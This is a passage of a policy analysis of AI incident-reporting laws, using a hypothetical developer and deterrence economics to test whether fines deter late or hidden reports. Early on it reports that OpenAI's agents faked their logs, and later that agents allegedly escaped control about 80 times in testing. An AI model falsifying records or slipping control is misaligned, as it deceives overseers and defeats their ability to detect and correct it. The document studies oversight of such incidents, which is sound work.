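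Companies have other reasons to keep some of this evidence. They need invoices for tax purposes, so proof of a large purchase of computing time will probably survive. Chat messages are much less likely to survive. In a 2023 antitrust case, a federal judge criticised Google for letting employees' chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours, despite its duty to preserve evidence.

That duty normally starts when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, the attorneys general wrote to the company to remove any doubt that the duty applied. They told it to keep all material on its "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion and warned that a court could punish it for destroying evidence. If nobody outside a company has heard of an incident, nobody will send such a letter, and routine deletion may erase the messages before anyone asks for them.

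Even well-kept logs can be unreliable because AI agents can fake them, as OpenAI's agents did. If an incident involves deception by an agent, the record of when it began may therefore be corrupted. Tickets and messages written by people are more reliable evidence of when the company noticed.

### A threshold notice that never arrives

Tarn trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations over 90 days. Day 0 is when the total passes 10^25, a third of the way through training. The notice is due by day 14, but Tarn never sends it. It releases the model in Europe on day 150. The dates below are rough guesses for each route.

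| Route | Likely date of discovery | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn's own late notice | About day 140, during legal checks before release | Tarn may decide to stay silent |
| Employee or contractor | Between day 30 and day 150, if at all | Few people know whether the legal department sent the notice |
| Outside evaluator | Between day 100 and day 150 | Secrecy terms in the contract |
| System card and the Commission's list | Day 150 | The card may not state the compute |
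| Outside estimate | Between day 160 and day 180 | A margin of error that may include the threshold |
| Victim or journalist | After day 150 | Nothing to notice unless the model causes harm or someone leaks |
| US state reports, California's summaries and Illinois's audits | Never | The model is below the states' threshold |
| Information request | Between day 180 and day 220 | The Commission first needs a reason to ask |

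Without a tip, the Commission would probably become suspicious around day 150 and get Tarn's compute records a month or two later. By then the notice would be about six months late. The missed deadline would be fairly easy to prove, because the training records would show when total compute passed the threshold.

If Tarn kept the model to itself, the Commission might never find out that it had missed the deadline. According to the Commission's FAQ, internal use can count as placing a model on the EU market if it is essential to a service that the company provides to others. If Tarn used the model only to run its customer service, it might still owe a notice, but there would be no release, no system card and nothing for outsiders to test. The Commission's best hope would be a report from an employee or from someone at the company that supplied the computing power.

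An unreported incident on day 0 would be even harder to detect. A regulator could find the model on sale five months later and learn nothing about an incident during its training. Even if the regulator heard of the incident, it would have to prove when Tarn became aware of it, which no compute record shows.

### Proposals for verification

ARI criticizes SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify compliance, and quotes Governor Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough". The criticism about verification is largely right, because most of these routes depend on someone choosing to talk or on an event becoming public. The exception is that Cal OES could compare summaries with incident reports every quarter without a tip, but a developer that wants to hide an incident can leave it out of both.

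In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, Ziosi and her co-authors call for California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and assessment. They also count how officials triage incident information among the early choices that will shape the law for years. Co-author Michael Chen has since joined Cal OES, so the office may take up these ideas.

With more outside evaluation, more people could notice an incident. Evaluators would be less useful for establishing when a company learned of it, because they mostly test what a model can do. To help detect missed deadlines, they would need access to incident records and permission to tell the state what they found.

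Two small changes to the reporting forms would help more. Cal OES could ask for the date on which anyone at the company first suspected an incident, much as the FDA does for medical devices. Lawmakers could also require large developers to declare every quarter that they have no unreported incidents. To hide an incident, Tarn would then have to sign a false statement, for which the Attorney General could arguably seek a separate penalty.

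## Whether the penalties are large enough to deter delay

Even if California caught every late report, a $1 million penalty would not deter a developer that gained more than $1 million by waiting. The EU's cap on fines is high enough to deter delays that would gain a developer much more. But most European fines for late notices under older laws were so far below their caps that a large AI developer could treat similar fines as a business expense.

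### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his model, people break a rule if they expect to gain more than they lose. A developer thinking of sending a late notification would compare its gain from the delay, B, with the detection probability, p, multiplied by the penalty, F. Delay pays if

B > p × F

The break-even probability is therefore B/F. If a delay is worth $2 million (B) and the penalty is $20 million (F), it is 10 percent. A developer that thinks its chance of being caught is lower than that will expect to gain by delaying. If B/F is above 100 percent, delaying is profitable even if the developer is certain to be caught.

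Becker also considered what enforcement costs society. Amherst College's *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker’s Crime and Punishment*, a handout for economics students, gives the total as D(O) + C(O, p) + bpfO, where O is the number of offences, D is the damage they do, C is the cost of catching offenders, p is the probability of conviction and f is the penalty. The last term is the social cost of the penalties, and b is close to zero for fines because they only transfer money. A state has to pay for investigators to catch twice as many late reports, whereas doubling the fine costs almost nothing. The model therefore favours large fines where detection is difficult, as it is for incidents inside an AI developer.

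The model assumes that the company delays on purpose, but Twitter and Booking.com seem to have notified regulators late mainly because their staff handled the breaches badly. A penalty can still affect how much such companies spend on their reporting process. Suppose a compliance team costs $900,000 a year and would prevent one late report a year. If each late report carries an expected penalty of $250,000, the penalty alone doesn't justify hiring the team.

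### The numbers for a developer with $30 billion in revenue

Suppose the hypothetical company Tarn has grown to $30 billion in annual revenue and would gain $10 million by reporting late.

| Penalty | Amount | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| EU cap, 3 percent of turnover | $900 million | 1.1% |
| EU fine at Altice's share of the cap | $22.5 million | 44% |
| EU fine at Booking.com's share of the cap | $1.6 million | Above 100% |
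| California, one violation | $1 million | Above 100% |
| New York, one subsequent violation | $3 million | Above 100% |
| California, 80 violations | $80 million | 12.5% |
| New York, 80 violations, with the higher cap from the second | $238 million | 4.2% |

If California were certain to catch Tarn and a court imposed the maximum, Tarn would still be $9 million better off for having delayed. In New York it would be $7 million better off, even as a repeat violator.

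The EU result depends almost entirely on how close the Commission's fine is to the cap. If the Commission applied the same share of the cap as in the five older European fines for late or incomplete notices, only Altice's share would produce a fine larger than Tarn's gain. The other four would produce fines of between $1.6 million and $7.2 million. If Tarn were instead fined the same share of turnover as Altice, it would pay more, because merger law caps fines at 10 percent of turnover instead of 3 percent. The fine would be $75 million, and the break-even probability would be 13 percent.

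The figure of 80 violations is the number of times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents during testing, though few of those incidents, if any, were reportable in California. The calculation assumes that Tarn gains $10 million in total by hiding all 80. If hiding each one were worth $10 million, the total gain would be $800 million, and California's combined cap of $80 million would again be too low. The actual gain would probably fall between $10 million and $800 million, since the first report would attract much of the scrutiny.

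If a delay has a one in four chance of being detected, California's cap can deter only delays worth less than $250,000, an amount Tarn takes in about every four and a half minutes. To deter a delay worth $10 million at the same detection probability, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million.

A legislature could instead base the penalty on the harm that a delay causes. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) surveys the standard analysis, in which the right fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection. Suppose that probability is one in four, and that there is one chance in 10,000 that an earlier report would have prevented a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm is then $100,000 and the right fine is $400,000, which California's cap allows. If the chance of preventing the disaster is one in 100, the right fine is $40 million. California's cap may therefore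 be adequate for a late report about a minor incident, but it is far too low for the incidents that the act is mainly meant to address.

### Where the gain from delay comes from

An incident report can be only a few lines long, and no law makes a developer stop training merely because it has sent a notice. A developer that delays gains by avoiding or postponing what might follow the notice, such as questions from investigators, a pause while engineers fix the problem, or scrutiny just before a launch.

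OpenAI has given some idea of the cost of a pause, though not a dollar figure. It paused some internal work on its Astra model until it could put better controls in place. In August 2026 it said that stronger security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that the safeguards needed a meaningful amount of computing power (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). These were costs of fixing the problem, so they would count as a gain from delaying a report only if an earlier report would have forced OpenAI to fix it earlier.

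If Tarn trains its models on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, an idle day costs $4.8 million. If its next model would raise revenue by 5 percent, or $1.5 billion a year, each day's delay to the launch costs about $4.1 million in sales. By either rough estimate, Tarn would gain $10 million by avoiding a delay of two to three days. The value of staying ahead of rivals is harder to estimate, but a customer that signs a yearly contract with a competitor while Tarn's launch is on hold may not come back for a year.

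Tarn would have to multiply these costs by the chance that a report leads to a pause. That chance is low in California, because Cal OES cannot order one. If there is a 1 in 20 chance of a two-week pause costing $5 million a day, the expected gain from not reporting is $3.5 million, which is still more than the cap for a single violation in California or New York. The expected gain would be higher in the EU, where the Commission can restrict a model and the threshold notice also sets a date for the provider's safety framework.

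For many incidents, Tarn will gain almost nothing by delaying a report. If the report would lead only to an acknowledgement, waiting saves Tarn only some of its lawyers' time, and even a small penalty should be enough to deter it. Small penalties fail when a report contains information that would make an authority act.

### Flat and daily penalties

California's penalty cap doesn't rise with the length of the delay. Once a company has missed the deadline, a flat penalty gives it very little incentive to file sooner rather than later. Economists call the incentive to stop at a smaller offence "marginal deterrence".

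The table compares a flat penalty of $1 million with a penalty of $1 million a day, on the assumption that Tarn gains $100,000 for each day it delays.

| Days late | Gain | Break-even with the flat penalty | Break-even with the daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | $500,000 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | $1 million | 100% | 10% |
| 65 | $6.5 million | Above 100% | 10% |

A daily penalty grows with the gain from delay, so the break-even probability of detection stays the same however long the delay lasts. The actual probability of detection may rise with a longer delay, because employees and journalists have more time to expose it. But under the flat penalty, the gain exceeds the penalty after ten days, so even certain detection would not be enough to deter a longer delay.

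The amount per day matters too. New York charges $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement, which would be 1 percent of Tarn's daily gain in this example.

Daily penalties can also produce absurd totals. Suppose Tarn honestly decides that a model's behaviour wasn't deceptive enough to report, and a court disagrees two years later. At $1 million a day, the maximum penalty would be $730 million for a mistake about an unclear definition. A legislature could avoid this by lowering the daily rate for reasonable mistakes. It could also cap the total, but a company that had reached the cap would again have no financial reason to file.

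### Why a late company may prefer silence

A company that files a late report reveals to the authority that it has probably broken the law. Suppose Tarn is 65 days late in California. If it files now, it expects a 60 percent chance that the Attorney General will sue and win $500,000, so the expected penalty is $300,000. If it stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that the state will discover and prove the violation, and a court would then probably impose the full $1 million, so the expected penalty is only $100,000.

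*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains how to remove this incentive. The authority charges companies that report themselves slightly less than they would expect to lose by staying silent. Tarn would face a guaranteed penalty of just under $100,000, so it would do better to report. The discount would hardly weaken deterrence, because breaking the rule would still cost Tarn almost as much as before. The authority also saves the cost of detecting companies that report themselves, and those companies bear less risk because they exchange a small chance of a large penalty for a small, guaranteed one.

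There is a complication when the offence is the delay itself. If late filers paid a low fixed charge, Tarn could wait until after its launch, file, and pay. The charge would therefore have to grow with each day of delay. Call Tarn's daily gain g, the daily charge for a late company that comes forward r, and the daily penalty for one that the authority catches d. The scheme works if

g ≤ r ≤ p × d

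The daily charge for confessing late, r, has to be at least as large as Tarn's daily gain from delay, or Tarn will delay and then confess. It also can't exceed the expected daily penalty for silence, or Tarn will never confess. If Tarn gains $100,000 a day and the detection probability is 10 percent, the daily penalty for detected silence, d, has to be at least $1 million. If d is $2 million and r is $150,000, a 65-day delay earns Tarn $6.5 million, but confessing then costs $9.75 million and silence costs $13 million on average. Tarn therefore does best by reporting on time and second best by reporting late.

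California's cap is too low for such a scheme. If the probability of detection is 10 percent, the total charge for a late filer would have to stay below $100,000, the amount Tarn gains from one day's delay.

The EU's cap on fines leaves plenty of room to penalize silence more than late notification, but the Commission would have to offer a much larger discount for coming forward than the 10 percent that Altice won in court. If the Commission fined every late AI provider it learned of and took 10 percent off for those that came forward, a late provider could expect to pay less by staying silent unless the chance of detection was above 90 percent.

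The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered larger discounts since the 1990s. If a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine but still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. An attorney general could announce a similar policy for AI notifications without a new law, although SB 53 would limit even the recovery of Tarn's gain to $1 million.

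### The case that small penalties are enough

A company usually loses more from a scandal than from the fine. Customers may leave, investors may sue, and a court may order changes that cost far more than $1 million. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack seeks such orders, and Cruise lost its permit after leaving the worst part of a crash out of its reports. The federal government may also apply informal pressure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. A developer that hid an incident might therefore put its next launch at risk.

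If these other costs came to $500 million, the break-even probability for a $10 million gain would be 2 percent, and it would hardly matter whether the penalty was $1 million or $3 million. But a company bears these costs only if someone finds out, and customers can't tell that a confidential report to Cal OES is missing, so these costs also have to be multiplied by the detection probability.

The evidence on reputation is mixed. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. Their reputational losses were about 7.5 times their legal penalties. If the same ratio applied to Tarn, a $1 million penalty would bring a further loss of $7.5 million, and the total of $8.5 million would still be less than the gain from delay.

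Companies that break environmental rules seem to suffer much less reputational damage. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that these companies' share prices fell by about as much as their legal penalties would explain. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found a similar difference among British financial firms. The firms' reputational losses were nearly nine times their fines when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but the market barely reacted when it had harmed outsiders.

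A late report to a regulator looks more like an environmental violation than like accounting fraud, because it deprives the public of a warning but usually doesn't cheat the company's customers. The exception is an incident that exposes customers' own data or systems, since they would have good reason to resent not being told.

The study closest to late notification concerns cyberattacks. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent after a company disclosed an attack and by about 3.6 percent after a withheld attack was discovered, a difference of $14.5 billion for a company worth $500 billion. Part of the difference probably reflects the severity of the attacks, because managers tended to withhold the more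 serious ones. The prospect of such a loss also didn't stop those managers from staying silent, which weakens the argument that concern for reputation is enough to deter delay.

A small fine may even encourage lateness. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres. Six introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, and the number of late parents roughly doubled. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty and started treating the fine as the price of extra childcare. A company with a legal department may behave differently from a parent, but $1 million is a very low price for a frontier developer to pay for a late notification.

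Reputational damage and lawsuits can therefore add a lot to a penalty when an incident has visible victims, but they are a poor substitute for a penalty when the incident stayed inside the company.

### How large penalties could backfire

Large penalties may discourage companies from looking for problems. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never examines its logs may never trigger it. Arlen (1994) described the general problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Monitoring employees prevents some crimes but also produces evidence that prosecutors use against the company, so if the penalties are high enough, the company may prefer to monitor less.

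Suppose Tarn's monitoring team finds ten reportable incidents a year and Tarn, despite its best efforts, reports one of them late. If the penalty for a late report is $100 million, having the team costs Tarn that much each year in penalties alone. A rival that doesn't monitor for incidents would pay no such penalties, because it would find none to report.

This is a good argument against large penalties for companies that search for incidents and report them a little late, but a much weaker one against large penalties for concealment. A law can also require the monitoring itself, as OpenAI asked California to do in August, and penalise developers that fail to do it. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois helps to some extent, because a developer that already has enough facts can't postpone the deadline by declining to investigate. It doesn't help if the developer has avoided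 collecting the facts.

The other worry is that fear of penalties will lead companies to report everything. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed how heavy fines for failing to report money laundering can lead banks to report transactions that aren't very suspicious, which makes the useful reports harder to find. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023.

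AI regulators are unlikely to face anything on that scale soon, because there are few frontier developers. If ten companies each reported 80 incidents a year, an office would receive 800 reports, or about three per working day. A small team could sort through these if most were short. But the number could grow quickly as companies run more agents, and DIGIT had announced only one full-time employee by September.

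Vague definitions make both problems worse, because a company that can't tell whether an incident is reportable has to guess, and a larger penalty makes a wrong guess more expensive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. Legislatures would do well to clarify the definition before raising penalties.

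### Other remedies

The table applies several remedies to a report that Tarn sends 65 days late, again with a gain of $10 million.

| Remedy | Maximum cost to Tarn | Break-even probability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | $65 million | 15% | Large totals for honest mistakes |
| State cap of 3 percent of turnover | $900 million | 1.1% | Courts may stay far below the cap |
| Personal liability | Prosecution of individuals | Not comparable | Proving what one person knew |
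| 30-day suspension of a licence for all products | About $2.5 billion in lost revenue | 0.4% | Too severe for most late reports |
| Power to halt a dangerous model | Nothing, unless the model is dangerous | Not comparable | A reason to hide incidents |

A cap set as a percentage of revenue would let a state's penalties grow with the industry. At present, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million line and about 0.003 percent for Tarn. But revenue is a poor measure for an AI developer that spends billions of dollars on training before it sells much, so a cap based on spending would suit such a company better. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, uses spending to decide which developers have extra duties. It defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at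 least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

Personal liability deters executives who gain little themselves when the company benefits from delay, because they can't treat even a small chance of prison as a business expense. The best-known example is Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief. Hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, and the company didn't disclose the theft for a year. Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.

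Penalties may lead senior staff to avoid asking about incidents so that they can truthfully say they didn't know. This would happen less if a named executive had to sign a quarterly declaration that the company had looked for unreported incidents and had none. American chief executives already certify their companies' financial reports and risk prison if they knowingly certify false ones.

Suspending a licence would cost Tarn far more than most fines, but an authority will hesitate to shut down a product used by millions of people over a report that was nine weeks late. If companies expect the authority to hesitate, the likely penalty is close to zero, however high the maximum. A narrower rule would bar a developer from releasing its next model until it has sent every overdue notice. The developer would then have a reason to file before each launch, much as a buyer has to notify regulators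 of a merger before lawfully completing it. The rule wouldn't help with a model that a company never intends to release.

The power to suspend a dangerous model protects the public, but it can make companies less willing to report. Suppose one model brings in a tenth of Tarn's revenue. A 45-day suspension would cost Tarn about $370 million. If Tarn thinks an honest report has a 5 percent chance of leading to one, it can expect to save about $18 million by staying silent. A legislature that creates this power therefore also needs to raise the penalty for not reporting.

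### Penalties in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to solving the flat-penalty problem. As introduced in July, it set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of its reporting rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The US Attorney General could seek the penalty, as could state attorneys general who opted in. They would also receive the reports. The bill cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

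The July bill also defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. A loss of control or a theft of model weights would count even if nobody was hurt. If Tarn failed to report 80 losses of control for 30 days each, the maximum penalty would be $2.4 billion, and the break-even probability for a $10 million gain would be about 0.4 percent.

Under the same bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A developer that disobeyed such an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate disobedience would be a crime. A late report alone wouldn't justify an order, since the Secretary would have to find that the model was dangerous. The tenfold difference between the daily penalties could tempt a developer to hide an incident, because the developer risks the higher penalty only after the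 government has learned enough to issue an order.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which proposed a penalty of $1 million per violation, including for failure to report, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. State attorneys general could have pursued penalties under the draft, but the federal government could have paused a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

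As of December, none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, so a developer that missed both a federal and a state deadline could presumably owe both penalties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new reporting duties on developers. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that companies hadn't been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The groups asked for binding federal standards and for states to keep the right to go further. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the act on 19 November.

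The other two bills rely more on controlling releases. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator could refuse approval because a notice was missing, each day without the notice might cost the developer a day of sales. An earlier bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, had a similar remedy, a ban on deploying a model unless its developer complied with a federal testing programme.

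The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft released on 2 December, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This could raise the detection probability more than any of the penalties, because the evaluators might see an incident on the day it happened. A flat $1 million penalty would still be too small, but the fine needed would be much lower. At a detection probability of 80 percent, a fine of $12.5 million offsets a $10 million gain, compared with $100 million at 10 percent. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. That would compensate companies such as Hugging Face, but it would give developers another reason to keep quiet about an attack that the victim hasn't noticed.

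Two narrower proposals deal only with emergencies, and few late notices would meet the standard of either. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

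Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the Act in early 2027, developers deciding whether to report an incident would still mostly be weighing state and EU penalties until the second half of 2028.
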